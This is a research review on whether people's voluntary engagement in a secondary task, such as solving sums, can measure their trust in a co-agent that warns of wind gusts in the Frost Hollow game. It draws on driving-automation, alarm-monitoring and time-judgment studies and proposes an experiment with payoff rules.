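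A shift in priorities can even reverse a comparison. O'Donnell and Eggemeier describe a case in which people favour the primary task when it is easy and the secondary task when it is hard. Secondary-task scores are then worse in the easy condition, so a researcher who looked only at those scores would conclude that the easy primary task was more demanding.

*You Cannot Optimize What You Cannot Measure* (Janaka, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of what one score can hide. A messaging system for smart glasses made people 40% faster at messaging, but their accuracy in a simultaneous physical activity was 96.6% instead of 99.1%, so their error rate was almost four times as high. These figures can't show whether the glasses made it easier to combine the two activities or only drew people's attention towards their messages.

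Janaka and colleagues recommend plotting a POC for such systems by trying different interface settings. But Navon and Gopher maintain that the only valid way to obtain a POC is to vary the person's priorities, through instructions or payment. People may change their priorities when the interface changes, so a curve that connects different interfaces could mix the effect of the interface with the effect of changed priorities.

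Even a properly measured POC doesn't always reveal the limits of a person's ability. People may avoid extra effort and settle for performance they consider good enough. In Navon and Gopher's words, the curve is then shaped by "what the performer wants and not so much by what he is able to". Practice can also raise the curve by making either task easier, so researchers who compare the first session with the fifth would need to repeat the measurement without a co-agent. With three instructions and two conditions, each session would need at least six trials, which would take half an hour at five minutes each.

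### Three uses of a secondary task

Researchers use secondary tasks for three different purposes, and the instructions determine what the results mean:

| Design | Instruction | Main measure | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload probe | Keep up the primary task and do as much of the secondary task as you can | Performance on the secondary task | How much capacity the primary task leaves |
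| Loading task | Keep up the secondary task, even if the primary task suffers | Performance on the primary task | How well the person does the primary task under extra load |
| Voluntary task | Work on the secondary task when you like, or not at all | When and how long the person works on it | How the person chooses to divide their attention |

O'Donnell and Eggemeier call the workload probe a "subsidiary task". They cite an experiment in which people tracked a moving target while judging whether each number they heard was higher or lower than the last. Heat and loud noise didn't reliably affect the tracking, but both led to more mistakes with the numbers. People apparently protected the tracking by giving it more of their attention.

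As an example of a loading task, O'Donnell and Eggemeier describe pilots who flew a simulator with either a standard instrument panel or a pictorial display while reading out digits. The pilots flew equally well with both displays when they had no digits to read or when the digits came slowly. The extra load revealed a difference at the two fastest rates, where they flew worse with the standard panel than with the pictorial one.

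Neither design measures trust directly, because people have to do the secondary task whatever they think of the co-agent. If they solve more sums with a co-agent than without one, they have probably handed over some of the timekeeping. But they may have done so reluctantly, because they couldn't count and add at the same time. A loading task makes this more likely, because it can push people to rely on a co-agent they doubt, much as the Army aviators followed more prompts when they felt busier.

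When the secondary task is voluntary, the person can ignore the sums and keep counting. If they work on the sums instead, they choose to accept a risk that depends on the co-agent, which is closer to trust as Lee and See define it.

### From solving sums to trusting the co-agent

It takes four premises to conclude that someone who voluntarily works on the sums trusts the co-agent:

1. The game still matters to them.
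2. Neglecting the game at that moment is risky.
3. The sums and the game compete for the same resource.
4. They are free to leave the sums alone.

A simple decision rule shows why each premise is necessary. Suppose that a person can spend each calm either counting or solving sums, and that they leave the timing to the co-agent if they choose the sums. Solving sums is the better choice when

value of the sums > value of the heat at stake × (chance of a hit with the co-agent keeping time − chance of a hit when counting)

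If the sums are worth 2 points, the heat is worth 10, and the person expects a hit in 5% of calms when counting, they should choose the sums if they expect a hit in fewer than 25% of calms with the co-agent. Their choice is therefore some evidence of how reliable they think the co-agent is.

If the person no longer cares about the game, the heat is worth nothing to them, so the sums are the better choice however bad the co-agent is. This could easily happen in a long study. The Frost Hollow participant was already sighing about the remaining sessions in his second set of notes. Trials without a co-agent would help detect the problem, because someone who has lost interest in the game will neglect it in those trials too.

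A person who cares about the game can also safely neglect it at some moments. In the random condition of the Frost Hollow, the wind never returned within 12 seconds of the previous gust, so anyone who knew this could have done sums for the first ten seconds of each calm without trusting the co-agent. Neglect is also safe when the gauge is empty, because there is no heat to lose. The timing of a person's sums can therefore be as informative as the number they solve.

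If the two tasks don't compete, the person can solve sums and keep counting. Their chance of a hit stays at 5%, and their opinion of the co-agent doesn't affect the choice. Competition may also fade with practice. O'Donnell and Eggemeier warn that a simple task that always requires the same response can become automatic, especially after more than a thousand repetitions. A person might then do more of the secondary task in later sessions while watching the game just as closely.

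Instructions are the most obvious threat to a participant's free choice of where to direct attention. A participant may also work on the sums because they assume the researcher wants them to, even if the instructions say otherwise. Some distractions capture attention before the person decides anything. Wickens mentions interruptions and sounds that divert people from more important tasks, so someone who turns to a secondary task when it beeps may not have chosen to neglect the game.

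Even when all four premises are true, the choice depends on more than trust. If the sums were worth 6 points instead of 2, solving them would be the better choice until the chance of a hit with the co-agent reached 65%. If the sums were still worth 2 points but the person were a poor counter who expected a hit in 40% of calms, the limit would be 60%. In both cases, someone who expected the co-agent to fail half the time should still solve the sums, although few people would call that trust. Self-confidence therefore affects this measure as it affects the others.

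Changing how many points the sums are worth can narrow the possible explanations. Suppose the good counter ignores sums worth 2 points but solves sums worth 4. The rule then implies that they expect between 25% and 45% of calms with the co-agent to contain a hit, provided they neither enjoy nor dislike arithmetic.

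## What have experiments found when people could turn to another task?

The closest existing test of a secondary-task measure took place in a driving simulator. Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, gave 30 drivers a car that kept its own lane and speed but couldn't steer around a stopped vehicle. While the car drove, they could search a touchscreen for a letter Q among Os. Each search earned one point. Drivers lost 15 points if they came within 76 metres of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes, and 25 if they collided or the car made an automatic emergency stop. The highest scorers won money.

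These rules meet several of the conditions for inferring trust from a second task. Drivers could lose points, and they couldn't look at the letters and the road at the same time. They completed roughly 145 searches in a ten-minute session, or one every four seconds, so a 15-point penalty cancelled about a minute's work.

Each driver did three sessions, which differed in what the car told them about stopped vehicles. In one session, it gave no messages. In another, a voice said "Stopped vehicle ahead" five seconds before the car would reach the vehicle. In the third, the voice gave this message a little earlier, then added either "Take control now" or "No action needed" at the five-second point, depending on the lane.

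| | No message | Warning only | Warning and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating after the session | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Share of time looking at the road | 18% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Time from the vehicle's appearance to taking control | 9.1 s | 8.0 s | 9.9 s |

Both kinds of message raised trust ratings and cut the time drivers spent looking at the road by about a third. The number of searches drivers completed gives weaker support for a secondary-task measure. Petersen and colleagues first tried to predict the number of searches from the trust rating and the type of message, and neither had a significant effect. Trust was related to the number of searches only when they let its effect vary with the type of message. In that analysis, drivers with higher trust ratings completed more searches if the car also told them what to do, but trust made little difference in the other sessions.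 The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for this interaction, although the test statistic implies about 0.005.

The car's limits probably explain why trust mattered only with the fullest messages. Without any message, drivers had to watch for stopped vehicles, however much they trusted the car to steer. With the warning alone, they still had to look up to check whether the vehicle was in their lane. Only the instruction could replace that check. This suggests that a secondary task can reveal trust in a co-agent only if the co-agent does enough for a trusting person to stop watching.

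Drivers also rated their trust after each session, so it is uncertain whether trust led them to do more searches or doing more searches raised their trust. Someone who had just completed many searches without a penalty had good reason to rate the car highly.

Petersen and colleagues also expected trusting drivers to wait longer before taking control, but drivers who heard no message waited longer on average than those who heard only the warning, despite rating their trust lower. The waits make more sense when compared with the timing of the messages. The instruction to take control came about nine seconds after the stopped vehicle appeared, and drivers took control about a second after the instruction. The simple warning came at about the same time, but drivers took control, on average, a second before it. As in the Frost Hollow, a cue that comes too late to be useful changes when people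 act, whatever they think of the system.

### Experience and traffic

He and Donmez (2019), in *The Influence of Driving Experience on Distraction Engagement in Automated Vehicles*, gave drivers more freedom to ignore the second task. On a screen beside the dashboard, 32 people could look through ten three-word phrases for the one with "Discover" in first place, "Project" in second or "Missions" in third. They started a new round whenever they liked. Half were novices, and the rest had held a full licence for at least eight years. Half of each group drove the simulator themselves, and the rest used automation that controlled speed and steering.

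He and Donmez counted how often drivers tapped the screen. Their statistical model implies these average rates:

| Taps per minute | Manual driving | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Novice drivers | 9 | 21 |
| Experienced drivers | 10 | 13 |

With automation, novices tapped 58% more often than experienced drivers (95% confidence interval 7% to 133%). Novices may have trusted the automation far more, as tapping would suggest if it were used as a measure of trust, but He and Donmez didn't measure trust. Everyone who used the automation had the same system, heard the same explanation of its limits and saw it fail once during practice, when a car ahead braked too hard for it to handle.

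Driving habits could also explain this difference. Experienced drivers looked at the screen more often than novices but for shorter periods, and their rate of glances longer than two seconds was 62% lower. They may have learned to keep their eyes on the road and carried that habit into automated driving, without trusting the automation any less. In the groups that had both the automation and the phrases, experienced drivers averaged 37 years old and novices 21, so the experienced drivers may also have been slower with touchscreens. The similar tapping rates in manual driving don't rule this out, because steering may have limited how fast both groups tapped. Across all 64 people in the study, half of whom had no second task, novices and experienced drivers didn't differ significantly in how risky they rated the drives.

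Each group had only eight people, and He and Donmez tested the manual drivers about four months before the others. The confidence interval is wide, so the true difference could be small or very large.

Drivers' engagement with another task can change from minute to minute on a real motorway. In *Drivers' engagement in NDRTs during automated driving linked to travelling speed*, Liu, Madigan and colleagues (2024) studied people in a test car that drove itself but could ask them to take over. They analysed 425 minutes of video in which 32 drivers were busy with non-driving-related tasks (NDRTs), such as reading a magazine or using a phone, and recorded every look away from the task. In 107 of those minutes, the driver never looked up.

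People looked up more when the car's speed varied more. When the standard deviation of speed within a minute is 10 kilometres per hour higher, the model predicts about 40% more looks away from the task, each about 1.1 seconds longer. Liu and colleagues suggest that drivers looked up to see why the car was braking or accelerating. They may also have trusted the car less at those moments, but nobody asked them about trust minute by minute. Drivers have good reason to pay more attention in difficult traffic even if their opinion of the car stays the same.

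Women also looked away from their tasks about 39% less often than men, although the study's questionnaires showed no gender difference in trust. Only seven of the 32 drivers were women, so this is weak evidence of a general gender difference, but it shows how easily groups in a small sample can differ in engagement without differing in rated trust.

Liu and colleagues point out that 32 of the 79 people in the full study worked on another task for at least a minute, and suggest that this indicates how many would trust such a car. The figure is weak evidence for this because the researchers chose only some of the videos, partly by how long the automation had stayed on, and had encouraged people to do another task on the last of their three drives. A safety driver also sat in the passenger seat with a second steering wheel and pedals, so people could ignore the road without depending on the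 automation alone.

### Tracking a target while an alarm watches the gauges

A second line of research uses the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA flight simulation that the US Army adapted for the aviators in the study by Ranes and colleagues. A person uses a joystick to keep a drifting circle inside a square while correcting any of four engine gauges that moves too far from its normal position. An alarm monitors the gauges and turns on a red light when it detects a problem. In the experiments described here, the alarm was 70% reliable, and people had to reset it even after a false warning.

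These experiments test whether another task changes trust. They don't test voluntary engagement, because participants couldn't choose to skip a task. Researchers made the tracking harder by having the circle drift off course more often, without changing the alarm's reliability.

Karpinsky and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Trust and Attention Allocation in Multitasking Workspace*, found that when the tracking task was harder, people trusted the alarm less and looked at the gauges less often. Their trust ratings fell for what the alarm did and how it worked, but not for why its designers had built it. The proposed explanation is that busy people see less of the alarm's behaviour and so misjudge it. This is incomplete, because people who see less could just as easily overlook the alarm's mistakes and trust it more. Karpinsky's team also found no difference in trust between false alarms and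 missed faults, so the next two experiments used only false alarms.

Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019) next added risk, in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*. They told half of their 40 participants that poor performance would make the experiment longer, but never carried out the threat. Average trust in the alarm's performance was higher when tracking was harder in the threatened group, but lower when tracking was harder in the other group, as Karpinsky's team had found.

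In *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022) varied people's priorities instead. They added a fuel-management task and gave each person a target for tracking accuracy, based on a practice run. One group had to track more accurately than in practice, while the other, called the "equal priority" group, could track less accurately. The researchers expected harder tracking to reduce trust mainly in the group that put tracking first, but it did so mainly in the equal-priority group.

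The ratings below come from five questions about the alarm's performance, with possible totals from 5 to 60:

| Experiment and condition | Easier tracking | Harder tracking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, no threat | 46.3 | 42.8 | −3.5 |
| 2019, threat of a longer experiment | 45.2 | 48.5 | +3.3 |
| 2022, equal priority | 45.5 | 40.4 | −5.1 |
| 2022, tracking first | 42.8 | 42.8 | 0 |

Chance could account for part of this disagreement. Both papers report Bayes factors, which show how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. The fall in the equal-priority group has a factor of 16.6, which is strong evidence. The rise under threat has a factor of only 1.9, and the fall without a threat has a factor of 0.75, which slightly favours no effect. The evidence that the threat changed the effect of harder tracking is stronger than the evidence for either of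 those changes, with a factor of 4.6. The title of the 2019 paper therefore overstates the evidence. The introduction to the 2022 paper also reverses the earlier finding by describing trust as falling only when people perceive high risk.

The experiments may also have produced different loads. In the 2022 experiment, harder tracking raised workload ratings from 66 to 77 on a scale from 6 to 126. In the 2019 experiment, it left them almost unchanged, at 49.8 and 51.7, so participants may have felt hardly any extra load when trust rose under threat.

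Differences in attention reconcile the results less well than the original explanation suggests. In the 2022 experiment, people who put tracking first spent 10% of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 14% in the other group. If looking less reduced trust, the first group should have trusted the alarm less, but the two groups' average trust ratings were almost identical, at 42.8 and 43.0.

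The wording of the questions may help explain the ratings. All five questions about performance ask in some way whether the aid helps the person perform well. A false alarm interrupts tracking, so an equally accurate alarm may be less helpful when tracking needs constant attention. Under threat, people may value the alarm's help more because a missed fault matters more. People who put tracking first also took longer to respond to false alarms (4.2 seconds against 2.5), perhaps because they waited for a convenient moment, in which case the alarm would have disturbed them less. This explanation fits the pattern, but nobody has tested it. If it is right, the ratings partly measured how useful the alarm was in the circumstances, not just how far people trusted it.

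The 2022 experiment also measured trust with the Jian checklist and found no clear evidence that load or priority affected it. All three experiments used an alarm with a 30% error rate. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, calls such rates unrealistically high, so the results may not apply to a co-agent that is nearly always right.

A second task used to measure trust may also change that trust. Researchers can't predict the direction of the change from these experiments, so they can't simply subtract it.

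### Missed failures and complacency

People who turn to another task may fail to notice when automation goes wrong. Researchers call this "complacency" when they think people check the automation too little because they assume it is working. The classic evidence comes from *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Participants used an earlier version of the same battery, tracking a target and managing fuel while automation detected and corrected engine faults. Sometimes the automation failed, and they had to deal with the fault themselves.

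Participants whose automation had constant reliability caught only about a third of its failures, while those whose automation switched between high and low reliability caught about four-fifths. In a second experiment, participants' only task was monitoring the engine, and they caught nearly all the failures whether or not the reliability changed.

People probably missed the automation's failures when they were busy because the other tasks took their attention. If a missed failure were a direct sign of trust, people must have trusted the automation too much when they were busy and stopped doing so when they had nothing else to do, which is harder to believe.

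Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, argued that missed failures don't prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch can't look at all of them all the time, and should look less often at whatever rarely goes wrong, so even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To prove complacency, researchers have to show that people looked less often than they should have.

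A sensible person might miss every automation failure when they have another task to do. Suppose an engine fault lasts 10 seconds, a person loses 20 points for missing it, and they lose 1 point in tracking each time they look at the engine. Looking every 10 seconds catches every fault. If the automation fails once every 100 seconds on average, this takes 10 looks per failure, so the person loses 10 points to save 20. If it fails once every 400 seconds, they would lose 40 points to save 20, so they should stop looking and miss every failure. If the researcher removes the tracking task, the person loses no points by looking and should catch every failure of the same automation.

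The example also shows that trust still matters under this argument. Someone may stop looking because they believe failures are rare, and that opinion of the automation may well be correct. Moray and Inagaki's objection is therefore strongest against calling the trust excessive. But someone may also stop looking because tracking has become harder, and their opinion of the automation may not have changed. Telling these two cases apart is the greater difficulty for measuring trust, because both leave the same record of missed failures.

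Later experiments haven't settled the dispute. *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018) compared automation that was 50% reliable with automation that was 90% reliable over three 30-minute trials. People monitored the more reliable automation less well, and their trust appeared to have little effect. Both sides can accept this result, because reliable automation might make people complacent but also gives them less reason to look.

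In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), ninety-six people supervised three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally among the three, although by Moray and Inagaki's reasoning they should have watched the least reliable display most, other things being equal. They may have trusted the system as a whole, as the researchers suggest, or they may not have learned which display was worst. They also caught fewer failures when their workload was high, and overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms.

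Handing over a task doesn't always make people feel less busy, either. The Army aviators scored higher when they kept the automation on for longer, but their workload ratings didn't fall significantly. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring it. If so, how long the automation is on can't be used to measure how much attention it frees, but performance on a secondary task might be.

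### The second task changes the answer

Tests with real cars show that the kind of second task affects both how quickly people respond and how much they say they trust the automation. In *Vehicle Automation Field Test* (Morales-Alvarez, Smirnov and colleagues, 2020), 13 people drove on a closed track at 60 kilometres per hour with a system that steered for them. They did nothing else, read tongue twisters aloud from a phone, or typed them on it. Twenty seconds after they let go of the wheel, a sound signalled that they should take it back.

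| | No second task | Reading aloud | Typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to put hands on the wheel | 0.74 s | 1.03 s | 1.21 s |
| Average number of looks at the road | 4.8 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Drivers who said they trusted the system | 11 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 3 of 13 |

The steering system was the same throughout. A researcher who treated slow responses or few looks at the road as signs of trust would conclude that drivers trusted the system most while typing, but the drivers reported the opposite. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues first took the drivers' absorption in their phones as evidence of trust, then noticed this mismatch.

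The drivers were following instructions, so their absorption shows little about what they would have chosen to do. Typing also occupied their eyes and hands, which is enough to explain the slower response. Their lower trust is understandable because a system failure would have had worse consequences while they were typing. They may also have reported whether they trusted the system enough to type, rather than whether it steered well.

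A follow-up test confirmed the effect on response time but not clearly the effect on trust. Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues (2021), in *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology*, tested 14 people at 30 and 50 kilometres per hour. At the lower speed, participants took control after 0.82 seconds with no second task, 1.23 seconds when naming the colours of printed words, 1.41 seconds when feeling for screws in a bag of chocolate balls, and 1.60 seconds when typing a text backwards. According to the abstract, the type of task also affected trust, but the overall test found no significant effect at either speed (p = 0.27 and p = 0.17).

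Even tasks that keep the hands free may affect trust, and not always in the same direction. In *Effects of Secondary Task Modality and Processing Code on Automation Trust*, Phillips and Madhavan asked 81 students to find knives in X-ray images of luggage with the help of an automated aid that was 70% accurate. In one of two blocks, the students also had to count how often a word or symbol appeared in a written text, or how often a word or sound occurred in a piece of music.

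| Second task | Trust without it | Trust with it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a written word | 47.0 | 49.9 |
| Counting a written symbol | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| Counting a sung word | 63.5 | 59.8 |
| Counting a sound in music | 46.2 | 50.6 |

Trust rose with two of the tasks and fell with the other two, and this difference between tasks was statistically significant (p = 0.014). Phillips and Madhavan suggest that some tasks made the students less alert to the aid's errors, while others kept them alert. They had predicted a different pattern, so this explanation needs to be tested in a new experiment. The groups all used the same aid, but their average ratings differed by up to 17 points even in the block without a second task. Comparing groups that did different second tasks would therefore mix the effect of the task with these differences between the groups.

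## How should a secondary task be designed to measure trust in a co-agent that gives cues?

Brenneis and colleagues proposed a second task for the Frost Hollow that would be voluntary and mentally demanding. A person absorbed in it while gathering heat would have to trust the co-agent to keep track of the wind, so the team expected engagement in the task to be a good measure of trust. Pilarski and colleagues repeat the suggestion but do not claim that engagement would be a good measure.

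Nobody appears to have published an experiment that carries out this proposal. The closest experiment uses a different game and a computer that gives no cues.

### A bonus task for people who hand over their work

In *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm*, Wahn and Schmitz (2024) asked 78 students to follow up to six moving targets among 13 distractors that looked the same. The students first did this alone. In the next 50 trials, they could leave any number of the targets to a computer, which always tracked perfectly. A student who left all six to the computer could do a bonus mental rotation task in the meantime.

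In two of the three experiments, the bonus task could raise or lower a student's pay by up to 5 euros, and students gained from it only if the tracking was accurate. Wahn and Schmitz reasoned, much as the Frost Hollow team did, that students should hand all the tracking to the computer only if they trusted it.

Students who knew in advance that the computer was flawless handed over the whole task significantly more often than students who knew nothing about its accuracy, so their choices depended partly on information that ought to affect trust. But the bonus task itself also seems to have made people readier to hand over everything. In an earlier study by Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), students did the same tracking with an equally good computer but no bonus task, and they kept about two targets for themselves even when they knew that the computer made no mistakes. The bonus task had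 this apparent effect even when it paid nothing, and Wahn and Schmitz suggest that people wanted to avoid boredom.

A secondary task can increase the reliance that researchers want to measure. A person who does sums in 70% of the calms between gusts might not have left the timing to the co-agent that often if there had been no sums. It is safer to compare conditions that all include the sums.

The students also made an explicit choice before each trial. The Frost Hollow proposal doesn't include one, so people could drift into the second task at any time, which makes their engagement much harder to interpret.

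### Losing count

A demanding task disrupts a person's sense of time. Block, Hancock and Zakay (2010), in *How cognitive load affects duration judgments*, combined 117 experiments, mostly on intervals of three seconds or more. When people knew in advance that they would have to judge an interval, a heavier mental load made it seem shorter. The average effect size was −0.46, which means that judgments under the heavier load were lower by 0.46 standard deviations. Some kinds of load had more effect than others:

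| What made the load heavier | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to information instead of only taking it in | −0.73 | −1.01 to −0.46 |
| Dividing attention or ignoring a distraction | −0.68 | −0.91 to −0.46 |
| Harder processing, such as difficult anagrams | −0.44 | −0.55 to −0.34 |
| Memorising the material for a later test | −0.28 | −0.78 to 0.22 |
| Unfamiliar material | −0.26 | −0.65 to 0.13 |
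| Switching between kinds of processing | 0.01 | −0.30 to 0.33 |

Solving sums aloud involves responding, attention and difficulty, the three kinds of load that clearly affect how people judge time. On average, people judged an interval to be 99% of its real length when they only took in information, and 84% when they had to respond to it. At those rates, someone who means to leave the warm spot after 16 seconds would leave after 16.2 seconds if they were only taking in information, and after 19.0 seconds if they were responding. If the wind came after 18 seconds, the person who was responding would lose their heat.

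This is only a rough guide to the Frost Hollow. Block and colleagues compared heavier loads with lighter ones and left out experiments that only compared timing alone with timing plus another task. The effect was largest, at −0.75, in eight experiments where people produced an interval of a given length, as a person does when counting towards the next gust. But it was only −0.14 and not significant in four experiments where people produced intervals repeatedly. The Frost Hollow also requires repeated intervals, since a new one starts after every gust. People may also learn to leave earlier after losing their heat a few times.

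Leaving earlier would not fully solve the problem, because a second task can also make timing erratic. *Involvement of Shared Resources in Time Judgment and Sequence Reasoning Tasks* (Brown, 2014) found that reasoning tasks made the intervals people produced longer and more variable.

Choosing the sums is a risk only if they compete with counting, so the proposal needs some interference of this kind. Brown, Collier and Night (2013), in *Timing and Executive Resources*, told people how to divide their attention between timing and a second task. The more attention people gave to timing, the better they timed and the worse they did on the other task.

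But the same interference makes it hard to interpret how long a person spends on the sums. Suppose somebody who doubts the co-agent tries one sum out of curiosity, five seconds into a 20-second calm, and loses count. They can't start a fresh count until the next gust ends. They can leave at once and give up the remaining heat, or wait for the cue, in which case they may as well keep doing sums. The log then records three-quarters of the calm as time spent on the sums, although they neglected the count only once, perhaps by accident. A better measure of trust is whether people choose to start the sums while they can still keep count.

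### Wanting to stop counting

Even a deliberate choice to start may have little to do with trust. *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), by Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, defines offloading as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, such as programming a phone to give a reminder. Waiting for a vibration instead of counting serves the same purpose. According to the paper's key points, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, people's tendency to offload depends on how demanding the mental work is and on how they judge their own abilities. These judgments can be wrong, so a person who underestimates how well they can count may hand the counting over to a co-agent they don't think much of.

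The Frost Hollow participant suspected that he gave up counting too early. He sometimes stopped gradually, "even without explicitly choosing to do so", and he might have started doing sums in the same way if they had been available.

A dislike of counting could make a person choose the sums more readily, even if they think no better of the co-agent. Under the decision rule for sums in the earlier example, a person should choose sums worth 2 points if they expect a hit in fewer than 25% of calms with the co-agent. If escaping the tedium of counting is worth another point to them, the limit rises to 35%.

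Making the secondary task demanding helps keep a researcher from mistaking a wish to save effort for trust, because switching from counting to arithmetic saves effort only if counting is more tiring. However, someone who trusts the co-agent completely may rest instead of doing the arithmetic, as the participant did when he let his mind wander, and the researcher would then mistake a dislike of arithmetic for distrust.

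### A choice before every calm

Researchers can address the first problem by recording a choice before each calm, separately from how well the person then does. One round of the game could go as follows:

1. While the wind blows, the person stands out of its reach and presses one of two buttons, for "sums" or "no sums".
2. The wind stops and they return to the warm spot. If they chose sums, they hear the first one through the headset and answer aloud.
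3. If the co-agent predicts the next gust, the right-hand controller vibrates three seconds before it. The sums continue until the gust begins.
4. The person walks clear, or the wind hits them. They then learn how many points they have earned and choose again.

The person chooses during the four-second gust, so the choice takes no time away from the calm. Both options require a button press, because a default would record a choice for people who hadn't made one. People who choose sums can stop answering at any time, and the software logs it if they do. The main measure is still the choice itself, because the number of sums solved depends too much on skill at arithmetic.

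The sums should come at irregular intervals. If one came every four seconds, a person could time their departure by counting four sums, without relying on the co-agent. The sums must also continue when the cue comes, because stopping them would give the person a second cue.

The type of task matters because some people may choose the sums and still try to count. Brown compared two tasks, judging sequences and judging similarity, and found that both disrupted timing. Keeping time also made people slower and less accurate at judging sequences, but it had less effect, or none, on their similarity judgments. Similarity judgments would therefore be a poor choice, because they would disrupt a person's count without revealing that the person was counting. Sums with several steps that must be done in order may work more like sequence judgments, and a pilot could check this by asking people to count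 during some sums and not others.

The pilot should also check that people notice the vibration equally well with and without the sums. Otherwise, some will stay in the wind because they missed the cue.

All participants should first practise the game alone, including several calms in which they have to do the sums. Newcomers would then have less left to learn while the co-agent is also learning, and would discover how badly the sums affect their count. Someone who expects to be able to count and calculate at the same time isn't knowingly taking a risk when they choose the sums.

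### Paying for both tasks

The person needs heat worth protecting in every calm, so the gauge should never be empty. The software could give them the same amount at the start of each calm, worth 10 points if they keep it through the next gust.

The sums could earn points independently of the heat, or only if the person also escapes the wind. Wahn and Schmitz used the second kind of payment, and it has an advantage here. If the reward depends on escaping, sums are the better choice when

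chance of escaping with the co-agent keeping time × reward for the sums > heat at stake × (chance of a hit with the co-agent keeping time − chance of a hit when counting)

With 10 points of heat at stake and a 5% chance of a hit when counting, the highest chance of a hit that a person should accept from the co-agent is:

| Reward for the sums | Sums always paid | Sums paid only if the person escapes |
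|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 25% | 21% |
| 4 points | 45% | 32% |
| 6 points | 65% | 41% |

Raising the reward from 2 to 6 points moves the limit by 40 percentage points if the sums always earn points, but by only 20 if they earn points only when the player escapes. Requiring escape also prevents people from giving up on the game and collecting points from the sums alone. The reward still affects the limit, so it has to be the same in all the conditions that researchers compare.

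### Which trials to compare

The comparison needs trials with no co-agent, with one that finished learning beforehand, and with one that is still learning. If the same person met both co-agents, a bad experience with one could affect their trust in the other, so it is safer to assign each person to one co-agent and give everybody some trials with no co-agent.

Each person could do eight five-minute trials, alternately with and without their co-agent, with half the people starting alone. This is one trial fewer than in the original sessions, which took about an hour. Alternating the trials can show how boredom or tiredness develops over the session. The original sessions couldn't show this because the three trials without a co-agent always came together, at the start or at the end.

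The wind could follow the drifting pattern, which makes counting useful but never certain.

The trained co-agent, which Brenneis and colleagues wanted as a baseline, must give the same lead time as the learning one. The timing of a program's cues normally varies while it is learning, but researchers can control that timing separately from what the program has learned. The original co-agents learned only from the wind, so the software could run their predictions in the background even during trials without a co-agent. Researchers could therefore run a learning program on the planned gusts in advance and record which ones it would have predicted in time. During the experiment, the controller would vibrate exactly three seconds before those gusts and stay still before the others.

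Three seconds should be enough, because walking to safety takes about 1.1 seconds, which leaves almost two seconds to notice the vibration and abandon a sum.

The learning co-agent would then improve by missing fewer gusts, not by warning earlier. If it learned slowly enough and was not reset between trials, it might predict half of the gusts in its first trial, three-quarters in its second and all of them in its third. The trained co-agent would predict every gust in all three. This arrangement is somewhat less realistic, since real learners also give late cues and false ones.

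### Gusts without a cue

In the fourth trial with the co-agent, both groups should meet a few gusts that come without a cue. These silent failures show what people were actually doing while they waited:

| | Leaves before the wind | Is still there when the wind comes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose sums | Was probably still keeping time | Depended on the cue |
| Declined sums | Was probably keeping time | Was resting or had lost count |

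The people in the bottom right cell either trusted the co-agent enough to rest or had stopped counting. The choice of sums alone would miss them. Some people who keep time will also leave too late, so researchers should compare the share of hits with the share in trials without a co-agent. Someone who always leaves very early will escape a silent failure without having counted carefully, but researchers could detect this from the heat they give up in other calms.

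A hit during the sums doesn't prove trust, since a disrupted count could equally have caused it. It does confirm that choosing the sums exposed the person to the co-agent's mistakes. The choice can count as evidence of trust only if it creates that exposure.

The failures have to come late because they are likely to change people's opinion of the co-agent. The first three trials then record trust before any failure has affected it, and the choices after each failure show whether engagement falls when trust should fall. The instructions should state from the beginning that the co-agent may miss a gust, because people who believed it couldn't fail would see no risk in depending on it.

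Three failures per person across 60 people would provide 180 failures, enough to estimate how often people in general depend on the cue but not to classify each person.

### Two tests of the measure

A separate experiment should change only what people know about the co-agent's reliability. Everyone would work with the same trained co-agent, but only half would learn beforehand that it had predicted, say, 98 of the last 100 gusts. If engagement measures trust, the informed group should choose the sums more often, especially in the first few calms, before the others have seen how good the co-agent is. The informed group should also report more trust in the co-agent, preferably on more than one questionnaire. Wahn and Schmitz used this method, which doesn't require lying to participants.

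Engagement in the sums should reflect people's trust that the co-agent won't miss gusts more than their trust that its cues are correct. A person doing sums is relying on the co-agent's silence to mean that no gust is coming. A false cue would interrupt their sums and make them lose a little heat, but a missed gust would make them lose everything they had at stake. Engagement could therefore stay high even when people have learned to doubt the co-agent's cues.

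The other test changes only the reward for the sums. A higher reward should make people choose them more often, so the raw engagement rate ought to move. The estimate of trust ought to stay the same once it takes the reward into account. To get such an estimate, researchers can vary the reward from calm to calm and find the amount at which a person chooses the sums half the time. At that point, the two sides of the decision rule are equal, so

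expected chance of a hit with the co-agent = (reward + chance of a hit when counting × heat at stake) / (reward + heat at stake)

Suppose the offers range from 1 to 4 points in one trial, and a person switches from declining to accepting at 2.5 points. With 10 points of heat at stake and a 5% chance of a hit when counting, they seem to expect a hit in (2.5 + 0.5)/12.5 = 24% of calms with the co-agent. In another trial, the offers range from 2 to 6 points. If the person still switches at 2.5 points, the estimate stays at 24% and the measure passes this test. If they now switch at 4 points, the estimate rises to (4 + 0.5)/14 = 32%, although the co-agent hasn't changed. The person would then be judging each offer against the others instead of against the risk, so the estimate would not be a usable measure of trust.

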